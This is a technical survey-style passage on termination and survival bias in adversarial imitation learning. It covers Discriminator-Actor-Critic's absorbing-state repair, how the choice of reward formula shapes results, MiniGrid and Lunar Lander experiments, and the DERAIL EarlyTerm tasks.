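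## Learning a reward for the state after the end: Discriminator-Actor-Critic

The Hopper agent trained on a constant reward collected more of it by staying upright, because the reward stopped when the agent fell. Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), removes this incentive by applying the discriminator to the absorbing state as well, so the agent keeps receiving a learned reward after the episode ends. DAC also uses a faster training method, which is independent of this change and doesn't concern episode endings.

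### Adding the absorbing state to the data

An ordinary discriminator has no data on the absorbing state, because recording stops at the last real step. To supply the data, the programmer adds to every state an indicator that is 0 in ordinary states and 1 in the absorbing state. All other numbers that describe the absorbing state are 0.

The program then edits every trajectory that ended in termination, in both the expert's demonstrations and the agent's own episodes. It redirects the last transition to the absorbing state and appends a transition from the absorbing state to itself. It leaves episodes that ran out of time unchanged.

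The discriminator trains on batches from both sets as usual, and it now also produces a value of D for the absorbing state. Whenever the agent learns from a stored transition, the program recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator.

Jena and colleagues object that the original code wraps the environment, which may be impossible on a real robot or behind a fixed software interface. This objection applies more to the code than to the method, because the published pseudocode edits recorded trajectories, which requires only a record of whether each episode terminated or timed out. Someone has to add this label to any old demonstrations that lack it.

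### What an ending is worth

With the repair, the return from the final step T onward is

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r(s_a)/(1 − γ)

where s_a is the absorbing state. The second term is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects there forever. At γ = 0.99 it equals 99 times r(s_a).

DAC's pseudocode uses the AIRL reward, which is 0 for a final step with D = 0.5. If the expert regularly reaches the end and the agent seldom does, D for the absorbing state might be 0.9. The reward there is then 2.20 per step, and the return from the final step is about 218. If the expert avoids the end and the agent keeps reaching it, D might be 0.1, and the return from the same final step is about −218. Without the repair, the return would be 0 in both cases.

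The correction also works for the two rewards that have only one sign. This table compares the future reward from ending the episode with the future reward from carrying on forever at D = 0.5:

| Reward | Carrying on | Ending, expert ends (D = 0.9) | Ending, expert avoids the end (D = 0.1) | Ending, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 69 | 228 | 10 | 0 |
| log D | −69 | −10 | −228 | 0 |
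| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 218 | −218 | 0 |

With the repair, each formula favours ending if the expert ends and carrying on if the expert carries on.

The fix also reverses the result of the three-state example. Each episode contributes one extra transition, which makes up a third of the expert's data and a fifth of the looping agent's, so D for the absorbing state is 5/8. With GAIL's positive reward, the expert's return is now 97.7 and the looping agent's is 96.4. An agent that already copies the expert perfectly earns 0.69 on every step, before and after the goal, for a total of 69.3. If it stepped back once, it would lose the 0.69 for that step and gain nothing.

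The extra transition works partly because it adds information about episode length, which the pooled steps alone lack. It appears once per terminated episode, so its share of the pooled data is 1/(T + 1), where T is the average episode length. If the agent takes longer than the expert to finish, the transition makes up a smaller share of the agent's data than of the expert's, so D for the absorbing state rises above 0.5 and finishing becomes more attractive.

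The expert's lead over the looping agent is small, however. About 96 of the expert's 97.7 points come after the goal, so a 2% error in the agent's estimate of that part would hide the difference. The repair gives the right incentive, but the agent may have to estimate the absorbing state's value accurately before it can act on that incentive.

Some researchers see all this as correcting a programming mistake. According to the blog post *Fujimoto et al., 2018 and Kostrikov et al., 2018* (2018), a reviewer of the DAC paper argued that the imitation algorithms were sound and the decision process had been implemented incorrectly. Kostrikov and colleagues partly agree in the abstract of the published version, where they blame the way standard implementations handle absorbing states. Ho and Ermon's theory did assume trajectories that never end, and the repair restores that assumption. But wherever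 the fault lay, the mistake was common enough to affect published comparisons.

### Bootstrapping or the closed form

The program could apply the formula for R_T directly, computing r(s_a)/(1 − γ) and adding it to the last reward. Kostrikov and colleagues tried this and found it "much less stable" than bootstrapping the value of the absorbing state.

The paper doesn't explain the instability, but the factor of 99 is a likely cause. The discriminator changes throughout training, and if r(s_a) shifts by 0.1, the shortcut immediately moves the target for every final step by 9.9. Bootstrapping instead moves the estimate V(s_a) gradually towards r(s_a) + γV(s_a). Even if each update set V(s_a) equal to that target, the estimate would need 69 updates to cover half the distance to its new value, so brief swings in the discriminator largely average out.

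*RAPID* (2025), a method for teaching drones to fly fast using a camera, had the opposite result. Bootstrapping at the absorbing state often made training unstable, and computing the value analytically helped. *RAPID* learns a value function directly and has no separate discriminator, so the better choice may depend on the type of algorithm.

### Tests with and without the repair

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the repair on two tasks that the agent has to finish quickly, where a positive reward should do the most harm. Both use a simulated KUKA robot arm at a table with three blocks. In Kuka-Reach, the arm must reach a specified block in as few frames as possible. In Kuka-PushNext, it must push one block along the table until it is next to another. The agent observes the position and orientation of each block and the gripper, and its actions move the gripper through space.

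People provided 600 demonstrations by steering the gripper with a hand-held controller while wearing a virtual-reality headset. These demonstrations vary more than a trained program's, and some take a poor route. The researchers kept every step of each demonstration and scored the agents only on whether they completed the task.

GAIL's positive reward failed completely without the repair, even with all 600 demonstrations, while DAC learned both tasks quickly. This fits the account of looping and loitering, but the repair may not have been the only difference between the two methods. DAC's pseudocode uses the AIRL reward, which discouraged looping in the three-state example without any repair. If the experiments also used that reward, it could explain some of the improvement.

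Their AIRL experiment supports the repair more directly than the Kuka tasks do, because only the treatment of the ending differed. They ran the AIRL discriminator inside DAC with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm both times. They conclude that AIRL also needs the repair, because of its negative bias early in training.

### Where the tenfold gain comes from

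The best-known result about DAC is that it needs, on average, about a tenth as much interaction with the environment as earlier methods, but we can learn little about termination from this result.

Kostrikov and colleagues compared DAC with GAIL and behavioural cloning on standard robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They gave each method four thinned demonstrations, as on Hopper, and averaged ten evaluation episodes for each of ten random seeds. GAIL can need up to 25 million practice steps on such tasks, or roughly 10 million with a newer training algorithm. DAC matched GAIL's scores with far fewer steps and was ahead on every task within the first million.

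The main reason is probably that DAC reuses old experience. GAIL is on-policy, which means it learns from what the current policy has just done and then discards the data. DAC, which is off-policy, stores past transitions in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly, using the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3. Its discriminator also trains on the buffer, so it compares the expert with a mixture of all the agent's past policies. In theory, DAC should reweight old data to match the current policy, but the researchers found that it worked well without this. They also added a penalty that keeps the discriminator from overfitting.

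GAIL and DAC therefore differ in at least four ways, and the tenfold gain reflects their combined effect. Kostrikov and colleagues present the absorbing states and the off-policy training as separate contributions. On a task like HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length, any advantage of DAC would have to come from something other than the absorbing states.

Jena and colleagues call the comparison between off-policy and on-policy algorithms unfair. They built an on-policy version of DAC and found it less sample-efficient than GAIL in small grid worlds. They suggest that the agent needs extra practice because it has one more reward to learn. The evidence is modest, with three random seeds and one kind of environment, but it suggests that the repair by itself may increase the amount of practice an agent needs.

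vluzko's replication matched DAC's performance on two of four MuJoCo tasks. The replication report suggested that a change in how the code handled terminal states might explain some of the differences. One reviewer wanted this resolved before publication, because absorbing states are central to the method. Adding them takes only a few lines of code, but small differences in those lines may affect the results.

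### How the repair changed a ranking

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) independently compare GAIL with and without the repair. Their paper, *SQIL*, introduces soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), a rival method that learns no reward. It assigns +1 to every transition in the demonstrations and 0 to every transition the agent produces. They thought it unfair to compare SQIL with a version of GAIL that had implicit information about endings, so they used the repaired version in their main experiments and put the original in an appendix.

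One of their tasks was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They trained the agents either from the expert's usual starting positions or from positions the expert never visited. The table gives the best success rate over 100 consecutive episodes, averaged over five seeds:

| Method | Usual start | Unfamiliar start |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.93 | 0.07 |
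| GAIL, original | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| GAIL, repaired | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| SQIL | 0.88 | 0.89 |

From an unfamiliar start, the original GAIL does better than SQIL, but the repaired GAIL does worse. The original used log D as its reward here, which favors ending the episode quickly, and a successful landing ends the episode. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the original GAIL was "accidentally biased in the right way". From the usual start, the two versions of GAIL do almost equally well, so the bias seems to help most where the demonstrations give the least guidance.

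The incentive to end episodes quickly can't explain the whole score of 0.98, since crashing also ends the episode and is easier than landing. The demonstrations must have helped the agent choose between them. The drop to 0.67 may not be due only to the loss of the bias. The repaired agent also had to learn an additional reward, and it had the same absorbing state for crashes and landings, a limitation that Jena and colleagues investigate.

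The ranking also reversed on Breakout, an Atari game, where the original GAIL beat SQIL but the repaired GAIL lost to it. For the Atari experiments, Reddy and colleagues used GAIL with the positive reward, which favours long episodes. A Breakout player has five lives, and the agent receives a termination signal after losing each one, so it encounters many endings. On Space Invaders, where the player has three lives, the original GAIL performed about as well as SQIL, and the repaired version did worse. On Pong, where episodes end less often, SQIL beat both versions.

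The two original versions of GAIL had opposite biases, and each bias happened to suit the task that version was tested on. A reader who saw only the uncorrected scores would have concluded that GAIL was better than SQIL at both landing and Breakout.

The bias made no useful difference in Car Racing, where agents steer from images. From the usual start, the original GAIL scored −34 and the corrected version −66, while SQIL scored 704. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the discriminator could not learn from the images. If so, a built-in bias about how episodes should end was not enough to make up for a useless reward.

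SQIL did not get this correction because it has no learned reward to apply it to, so it treats the state after the end as worth zero. Reddy and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because SQIL performs well both on tasks where ending the episode is good and on tasks where it is bad. That is reasonable evidence against a strong bias, but it doesn't show that the comparison between the two methods was fair. In a much larger test, Orsini and colleagues found that the positive reward's advantage on variable-length tasks disappeared once they added the absorbing state.

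### Equal access to the leak

The imitation library's maintainers correctly object that the fix does not stop the information leak, and an extreme case shows how much can still leak.

If the discriminator in a repaired GAIL received only the indicator, it would have information about whether the episode had ended but not about what the agent did. In CartPole, a skilled expert balances the pole until time runs out, so the absorbing state would appear only in the agent's data. The reward for that state would become very low, and the agent would learn to keep the pole up. In MountainCar, the expert's episodes terminate at the flag, so the reward for ending would be high until the agent finished about as quickly as the expert. In Hopper, the same agent would have good reason to stand still, because doing so would avoid termination.

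This learner could do well on all three tasks without copying a single movement. The repair still helps, because the agent now learns from the demonstrations whether ending is good or bad, whereas the reward formula previously determined this in advance. But one demonstration can be enough to show which it is, and much of what the agent learns then comes from the stopping rule.

Equal access to the leak is enough for a fair comparison if a researcher wants to know which of two learned rewards is better, trains an agent on each with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and uses a task on which the leak alone leaves an agent well short of the expert. Both agents then get similar help, and a clear difference between their scores probably reflects the rewards. If the leak is enough for a perfect score, as in CartPole, both agents can reach the maximum, and the comparison can't show which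 reward is better.

When two agents have equal access, the one with the faster reinforcement learning algorithm will still learn to stay upright sooner, so it will lead after a fixed amount of practice even if its learned reward is no better. This affects comparisons between whole systems, such as DAC and GAIL at a million steps. Behavioural cloning has no access, so repairing GAIL cannot make a comparison between them fair.

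Claims about how much an agent learned from its demonstrations are harder to defend. Kostrikov and colleagues plot scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert, and a Hopper agent that only stands still would appear about a third of the way up. A high score from four demonstrations also makes imitation seem to need less data than it does, because the stopping rule supplied some of the information that the demonstrations would otherwise have had to provide. The same agent might do much worse on a real task where nothing stops the episode after a mistake.

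How much results are overstated depends on how much the stopping rule reveals about the task. The imitation library's maintainers allow an exception for a robot learning to solve a Rubik's cube when episodes end if it falls over. Staying upright helps the robot practise but does not show it how to solve the cube. Even then, the maintainers ask researchers to disclose the information leak prominently.

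Researchers can turn off early termination when it gives the agent information about the task. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) did this in Lunar Lander, where an agent learns to avoid crashes even without any reward from the environment, because a crash ends the episode. The change was meant to make the task harder by leaving the agent to learn from the demonstrations that crashing was wrong.

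## Grid worlds that can end in success or in failure

In DAC, every terminated episode leads to the same absorbing state, whether the agent completed the task or failed. Jena and colleagues suspected this would mislead an agent in tasks that can end either way, such as picking up a glass that might break. They compared DAC with three reward formulas on five small tasks. They also trained agents on constant rewards, which shows how much of each task an agent can solve without demonstrations.

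### Five tasks and their endings

The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of simple environments in which an agent moves around a grid of squares and handles objects. Every episode stops at a time limit, but other events can end it sooner:

| Task | Ends in success when the agent | Ends in failure when the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | reaches the goal square | – |
| DoorKey | finds a key, unlocks a door and reaches the goal behind it | – |
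| GoToDoor | opens the red door | opens any of three other doors |
| RedBlueDoors | opens the blue door after the red one | opens the blue door first |
| DistShift | reaches the goal square | touches lava |

MiniGrid also has a "done" action that lets an agent declare a task finished. Jena and colleagues disabled it so that only events in the environment could end an episode. Their GoToDoor therefore differs from the standard task. According to *Go To Door*, a documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains MiniGrid, the agent has to choose "done" beside the correct door, and a wrong door does not end the episode. Jena and colleagues' RedBlueDoors follows the same rules as the Farama Foundation's *Red Blue Door*.

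The expert was a policy trained with PPO. It supplied 1,000 episodes of about ten steps each, or roughly 10,000 state-action pairs, about fifty times as many as in the thinned Hopper demonstrations. Objects changed place and colour between episodes, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a route. The researchers trained every imitation agent with PPO too, using three random seeds, and tested each trained agent on 20 episodes. The table gives the share of those 60 episodes that ended in success:

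| Training reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant +0.69, no demonstrations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.69, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC, on-policy version | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
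| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

### What the stopping rule teaches by itself

With its positive reward, GAIL failed on all five tasks, and every episode ran to the time limit. Survival bias predicts this for any γ above the 0.618 threshold from the oracle argument. The agent did about as badly as one trained on a constant positive reward, so the 10,000 expert steps made almost no difference.

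An agent trained on the negative constant reward can increase its return only by ending the episode sooner. It succeeds every time on Empty, because reaching the goal is the only way to end early. A perfect score on Empty therefore doesn't distinguish a good imitator from an agent trained only to stop. DoorKey also has only one early ending, but the agent must first find the key and use it, and a constant reward doesn't guide it toward either step. The score of 0.25 suggests that the stopping rule is enough to set the goal in DoorKey but not to show the agent how to reach it.

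GoToDoor separates the two kinds of agent better, because most of its endings are failures. Jena and colleagues report a success rate of 0.25 in their text, explaining that the agent goes to the nearest door, which is red one time in four, but their table gives 0.38. If the true rate were 0.25, 60 independent episodes would give 0.38 or higher less than 2% of the time, so the two figures may come from different measurements. Both are far below the 0.93 that log D achieved with demonstrations.

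RedBlueDoors is the most informative of the five tasks. The quickest way to end an episode is to open the blue door at once, which counts as failure, and the constant-reward agent never succeeded. The 0.83 for log D must therefore be due in large part to the demonstrations. Jena and colleagues conclude that termination bias is not enough to learn the three tasks with failure endings. That is true of RedBlueDoors, but on DistShift termination bias alone led the constant-reward agent to succeed 65% of the time, even though it could also have ended the episode by touching lava.

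With only three seeds, small differences in the table mean little. The ± figure beside each rate, such as 0.25 ± 0.43, measures the spread of single pass-or-fail episodes (0.43 is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75), not how much the three trained agents differed. The 0.25 on DoorKey could come from three agents that each succeed a quarter of the time, or from one that usually succeeds and two that never do.

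The comparison also lacks behavioural cloning, which might have done well with 10,000 expert steps on such small grids. Its score would have shown how much an agent can learn from the demonstrations without help from the stopping rule.

### One absorbing state for every ending

DAC scored 0.26 on GoToDoor, about what an agent would get by opening doors at random. Jena and colleagues attribute this score to the shared absorbing state, and some arithmetic shows how it could be the cause.

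Suppose the expert finishes more quickly than the agent, so that D for the absorbing state is 0.9. With the AIRL reward and γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards after the episode ends then add up to about 218, whichever door the agent opened. Only the reward for the final step depends on the door. If D is 0.9 for opening the red door and 0.1 for opening another, that reward is 2.2 or −2.2, and the totals are about 220 and 215. A 2% error in the agent's value estimates would hide that difference. Each step of delay also reduces the total by about 1%, so if the earlier steps give no reward, a wrong door that is at least three steps nearer gives a higher return than the red one.

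The problem should shrink as training proceeds. Once the agent ends its episodes as quickly as the expert, D for the absorbing state falls towards 0.5 and the AIRL reward there falls towards zero. Which door is better then depends on the reward for the final step. The shared state therefore makes learning harder, but it doesn't make the wrong door the best choice for an agent that fully matches the expert.

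The other results fit the explanation less well. On RedBlueDoors, where the wrong ending is also the quickest, DAC succeeded 70% of the time, so it could distinguish good endings from bad ones there. On DoorKey, which has no failure ending, it still did not succeed 17% of the time. Something other than the shared state must have lowered its success rate on that task, and may have done so on the others.

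DAC's low scores may be due to Jena and colleagues' on-policy reimplementation, which learned slowly, possibly because the reward for the absorbing state was unstable. They tested it only on the five grid tasks, so we don't know whether it matches the original on the robot tasks where DAC did well. The low scores show how an on-policy variant performed after limited training, and the original algorithm might have done better.

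A designer could instead create separate absorbing states for success and failure. The environment would then have to signal which kind of ending had occurred, and in GoToDoor that signal would reveal whether the agent had chosen the right door. The method in *Arrive and Survive* needs only a one-bit signal because it is designed for tasks that terminate on failure. In GoToDoor, a one-bit termination signal would be the same for every door.

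In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) avoid the absorbing state. They work with BabyAI, a set of MiniGrid tasks with written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". Their discriminator takes the instruction and the whole episode as input, and the agent receives a single reward on the last step. They chose this design partly to avoid survival bias, since a longer episode brings no additional rewards. A wrong ending can also receive a lower reward than a right one.

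This design leaves a different problem. As the agent improves, more of its episodes succeed, but the discriminator learns to reject them because they came from the agent. Żołna and colleagues call these episodes false negatives and report that, because of them, plain GAIL could not solve any of their four levels. One of their remedies is an additional discriminator that learns to tell complete expert demonstrations from ones cut short, so the agent can learn from the expert what a finished task looks like.

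### The argument for a reward with two signs

Jena and colleagues propose a simpler remedy than DAC. They use log D − log(1 − D) as the reward and leave episode endings unchanged. They call such a reward "neutral" because it can be positive or negative, and argue that it overcomes both survival bias and termination bias.

Their argument uses an oracle discriminator that gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other. Suppose an agent follows the expert until one step remains. If it takes that step, it earns R. If it alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one, it earns

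−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ)

which is about −0.5R at γ = 0.99. If it ends the episode with a wrong action, it earns −R. Finishing as the expert does is best for every γ between 0 and 1. With the earlier oracle, which gave zero for a wrong action, the same loop earned almost 50R.

The proof assumes that each wrong action lets the agent take only one more right action. If a single wrong action sent it two steps back along the expert's path, it could collect 2R for every R it lost, and looping forever would earn about 33R. A real discriminator would probably correct this, because the reward becomes negative for steps that the agent takes relatively more often than the expert.

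More seriously, the argument applies only to an agent that can already act like the expert. If an agent takes the expert's action with probability q at each step, its average reward per step is (2q − 1)R, which is negative when q is below one half. An untrained agent choosing at random among six actions would match the expert about one time in six and lose about 0.67R per step. Until it improves, its best option is to end the episode. The oracle's rewards therefore produce the same early negative bias that Kostrikov and colleagues describe for AIRL.

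In MiniGrid this bias may help. The expert always ends the episode, usually within about ten steps, so an early push to stop leads the agent towards the goal on Empty and DoorKey. The two-signed reward's perfect scores on those tasks are therefore consistent with either an unbiased reward or one with a useful negative bias. The negative constant is a better control than setting D to 0.5, which would not expose the bias because it makes the two-signed reward zero.

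The tasks that can end in failure provide stronger support. On GoToDoor, log D ended episodes sooner than the two-signed reward but succeeded slightly less often, as termination bias would predict. However, the two-signed reward succeeded in only about two more episodes out of 60 than log D on GoToDoor, five more on RedBlueDoors and seven more on DistShift. Even if all 60 episodes were independent, only the DistShift difference would be hard to explain by chance, and episodes by the same trained agent are not independent. The results are clear evidence that the two-signed reward beats the positive one on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it beats log D.

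### Tasks in which ending early means failing

In all five MiniGrid tasks, the expert finishes quickly. An unbiased reward should also work when the expert tries to keep the episode going. The two-signed reward appears to fail in that case, since Kostrikov and colleagues found that AIRL needs the absorbing-state repair in tasks with a survival bonus.

DAC's pseudocode already uses the two-signed reward, so Jena and colleagues may have compared this reward with itself. If their version of DAC kept it, the last two rows of their results differ mainly in whether the agent learned a reward for the absorbing state. In that case, learning the absorbing-state reward lowered the score on four tasks and left it unchanged on Empty. That would not contradict Kostrikov and colleagues, because a negative bias can make a walking robot fall but help another agent reach a goal.

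Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested eight reward formulas on six simulated robots, apparently without the absorbing-state repair. In Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and BipedalWalker, a fall or a bad position ends the episode. In HalfCheetah and Reacher, episodes run to a fixed limit. The table gives results for five of the formulas with GAIL, PPO, five demonstrations and five seeds, on a scale where 1 is roughly the expert's level:

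| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| D | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| e^D | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

With fixed-length episodes, all five reward formulas did about equally well. When a fall ended the episode, the reward that can be positive or negative failed completely on three tasks and did poorly on the fourth. This is strong evidence against calling that reward unbiased, since it learned from the same demonstrations as the formulas that succeeded.

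A positive reward was not sufficient either. The reward e^D lies between 1 and 2.72, so even the least expert-like step receives at least 1. Wang suspects that this minimum harms early training. It would also make the reward similar to the constant reward in the earlier Hopper experiment.

Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought, while the opposite bias is common. The choice of tasks alone could produce this pattern. None of the six tasks mainly requires an agent to end the episode quickly, so a positive reward is either harmless or helpful. Jena and colleagues used tasks that do require this and reached the opposite view of which formula is safe. Each conclusion holds for the endings in its own benchmark but doesn't establish that a formula works for both kinds of task.

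The learning algorithm may also matter. On BipedalWalker, the two-signed reward did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, so the reward's early negative bias does not always prevent an agent from learning to stay up. Wang ran PPO with Kostrikov's public code but wrote the TD3 version separately, so the improvement could come from the algorithm or from another difference between the two programs.

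### A bounded reward found by search

The sign is only part of a formula's shape. Chirra and colleagues used a language model to combine and modify existing formulas, trained agents on 200 candidates, and kept those that brought the agent's behaviour closest to the expert's. They ran the search on the miniature Space Invaders. The winning formula simplifies to

r = D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²)

This reward always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.25 at D = 0.5 but only 0.001 at D = 0.1, so clumsy behaviour earns almost nothing. GAIL's positive reward falls from 0.69 to 0.11 over the same range. On the other miniature games, with 16 seeds, agents trained on this reward did significantly better than those trained on the GAIL, AIRL or log D rewards.

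In the earlier example, where the expert finishes in ten steps with D = 0.5, the formula gives the expert a return of about 2.4 and the agent that loiters forever at D = 0.1 a return of about 0.12. Under GAIL's reward, the loitering agent had the higher return, 10.5 against 6.6. But the new formula does not prevent looping in the three-state example, where the expert's return is 0.78 and the looping agent's is 1.01. Repeating a step that the expert also takes still increases the return, because the reward for that step stays positive.

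If losing ends the game, a formula that favours long episodes has an advantage, so the search could not have detected this weakness. The follow-up tests used simulated robots with fixed-length episodes, which also hide the problem. We don't yet know how the formula would perform on DoorKey or GoToDoor.

### Removing the crash from Lunar Lander

Changing the ending while keeping the formula fixed gives a more direct measure of what the stopping rule contributes. The Lunar Lander experiment in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* provides such a measure. Agents learned from ten human demonstrations, either in the standard task or in a version where every episode ran to the time limit. The scores are averages over 50 test episodes:

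| Method | Standard task | Time limit only |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 100 | 100 |
| GAIL, reward −log(1 − D) | 258 | 170 |
| GAIL, reward D | 251 | −69 |
| Support-weighted, reward D | 263 | 257 |
| Human expert | 254 | 254 |

GAIL with the bounded reward D beat behavioural cloning by 150 points in the standard task but lost to it by about 170 once a crash no longer ended the episode. The standard scores alone would also have made the two versions of GAIL look almost equally good.

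In the modified task, GAIL with the logarithmic reward landed from some starting positions and hovered near the goal from others. The learned rewards suggest that it hovered because, at the goal, switching the engines off earned only slightly more reward than other actions. The paper attributes the hovering to survival bias, but hovering cannot prolong an episode that always runs to the time limit. The support-weighted method, which multiplies D by a score for how closely a step resembles the expert's data, gave a much larger extra reward for switching the engines off. It lost only six points when the crash ending was removed.

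## EarlyTerm: one algorithm, three implementations, opposite results

The Lunar Lander experiment changed how episodes ended within one task, while *DERAIL* includes two tasks with the same states, actions and ending but different goals. In one, the agent should avoid the ending, and in the other, it should reach the ending as soon as possible. Freire, Gleave, Toyer and Russell, who built the suite, ran three public implementations of GAIL on both tasks. Each implementation matched the expert on one task and did worse than random on the other, but they did not all fail the same task.

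### One fault per task

Most imitation learning benchmarks aim for realism. *DERAIL* argues that this makes them slow and unreliable, and that a bad score can have many causes. An agent that does poorly on Hopper, for example, may have explored too little, overfitted to the demonstrations or learned to fall over. *DERAIL* complements these benchmarks with small tasks that each test one thing, much as a unit test checks a single function.

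Branching, for example, tests exploration by requiring the agent to make ten correct choices in a row before it receives any reward. NoisyObs tests robustness by adding twenty random numbers to the agent's observations. The researchers also wanted tasks that check for common design flaws, such as episode termination bias.

### Three states and ten steps

The two tasks for this flaw, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, adapt the three-state example of Kostrikov and colleagues. Every action in the start state leads to a middle state, where the agent can either go back to the start or move to a final state, which ends the episode. If it keeps going back, the episode stops after ten steps.

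Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best plan is to go back and forth for all ten steps in EarlyTerm+ and to leave as soon as possible, after two steps, in EarlyTerm−.

An agent that chooses at random leaves half the time whenever it reaches the middle state. It has five such choices at most, and its average episode lasts 3.875 steps. The researchers scale all scores so that a random agent gets 0 and the expert gets 1. Counting one reward per step, this gives:

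| Behaviour | Average steps | Return, EarlyTerm+ | Score, EarlyTerm+ | Return, EarlyTerm− | Score, EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at once | 2 | 2 | −0.31 | −2 | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 | −3.9 | 0 |
| Stays to the end | 10 | 10 | 1 | −10 | −3.27 |

The penalty for the wrong behaviour is about ten times larger on EarlyTerm− because a random agent already leaves early there, which makes the baseline high. EarlyTerm− scores below −1 are raised to −1 to keep them comparable with scores on other tasks.

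### What only the demonstrations can reveal

An imitation learner never observes the true reward, so the only difference it can observe between EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− is in the expert's demonstrations. An algorithm that ignores the demonstrations therefore behaves the same way in both tasks. If its episodes last L steps on average, its average returns are L and −L, which add up to zero. An algorithm that has learned both tasks gets 10 and −2, which add up to 8.

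CartPole and MountainCar also reward opposite behaviour, but they differ in almost everything else. If an algorithm does well on CartPole and badly on MountainCar, the cause could be survival bias or the difficulty of finding the flag. The EarlyTerm pair rules out the second explanation because even a random agent finds the exit within a few steps.

Too little data is not a plausible explanation either. The researchers gave each imitation algorithm 500,000 steps of optimal demonstrations, the same number it had for practice. On EarlyTerm−, that is 250,000 copies of the same two-step route. They trained each algorithm with 15 random seeds and calculated the exact expected return of every trained policy, so luck during testing could not affect the scores. They left most settings at their defaults.

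### Opposite failures under one name

The three implementations of GAIL came from imitation, from Stable Baselines (a general reinforcement learning library) and from code that Justin Fu, the first author of the AIRL paper, published for inverse reinforcement learning. The results were:

| Implementation | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitation | matches the expert | worse than random | survival bias |
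| Stable Baselines | matches the expert | worse than random | survival bias |
| Fu's code | worse than random | matches the expert | termination bias |

The below-random scores show that these agents learned to do the opposite of what the expert did. An implementation that had failed to learn would behave roughly like the random agent and score near zero.

With GAIL's positive reward, this can happen even if the discriminator is perfect. On EarlyTerm−, let p be the probability that the agent leaves each time it reaches the middle state. Leaving makes up half of the expert's steps and a fraction p/2 of the agent's, so a perfect discriminator outputs D = 1/(1 + p) for that step, and the agent earns ln((1 + p)/p) for leaving. Moving from the start to the middle state always has D = 0.5 and earns 0.69, while going back earns nothing.

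As in the earlier example, the reward for leaving rises as the agent leaves less often, but an agent that leaves also stops receiving rewards of 0.69. If rewards are not discounted and the agent cannot observe the time, the two effects balance when p is about 0.16. The agent then stays for 7.3 steps on average, nearly twice as long as a random agent, and scores about −1.8.

The failure of Fu's code on EarlyTerm+ is harder to derive. The researchers infer from the agent's behaviour that its rewards are mostly negative, which fits log D. But the expert never leaves in this task, so a perfect discriminator would assign leaving a probability of zero, and log D would make the penalty infinite. Even an imperfect discriminator might deter the agent from leaving. An agent that copies the expert and has D = 0.5 at each step faces nine more penalties of 0.69 when it first reaches the middle state.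 Leaving is worse than staying if D for leaving is below 1/512, which a neural network can easily output.

So if the reward was log D, the bias alone did not guarantee failure. The agent may have learned to leave before the discriminator became confident enough to deter it, and an agent that always leaves no longer learns what reward it would get for staying. A cap on the penalty in the code could also have led the agent to keep leaving.

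### The reward line in the code

The current code of the imitation library supports the diagnosis of survival bias. It computes −log(1 − D), and its comments correctly derive this formula from the algorithm Ho and Ermon printed, so the bias comes from following the paper, not from a programming mistake. This code is newer than the 2020 version the researchers tested, but the formula predicts exactly the results they found.

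The evidence for Stable Baselines is less direct. Its *Source code for stable_baselines.gail.model* defines GAIL as a thin layer over TRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ho and Ermon used, and the class contains no reward formula. The reward's positive sign is inferred from the agent's behaviour, as the negative sign is for Fu's code.

Tianshou's GAIL code uses the same positive formula as the imitation library, but another public GAIL implementation, pytorch-a2c-ppo-acktr-gail, uses the AIRL reward. A GitHub user noticed that two consecutive lines in its code cancel each other out. The first converts the discriminator's raw output into a probability, and the second converts it back. The reward is therefore the raw output itself, which equals log D − log(1 − D).

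Chirra and colleagues divide adversarial imitation into two parts: estimating how much more often the expert takes a given step than the agent does, and turning that estimate into a reward. They note that research has concentrated on the first part. The second is often one line of code, and a reader who knows only that a paper used GAIL cannot tell what that line was.

### Preference learning and clips of equal length

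The tests also covered deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which learns a reward from comparisons of short clips. The true reward determined the outcome of each comparison, so human error played no part. On the EarlyTerm pair, some runs matched the expert while others did no better than random.

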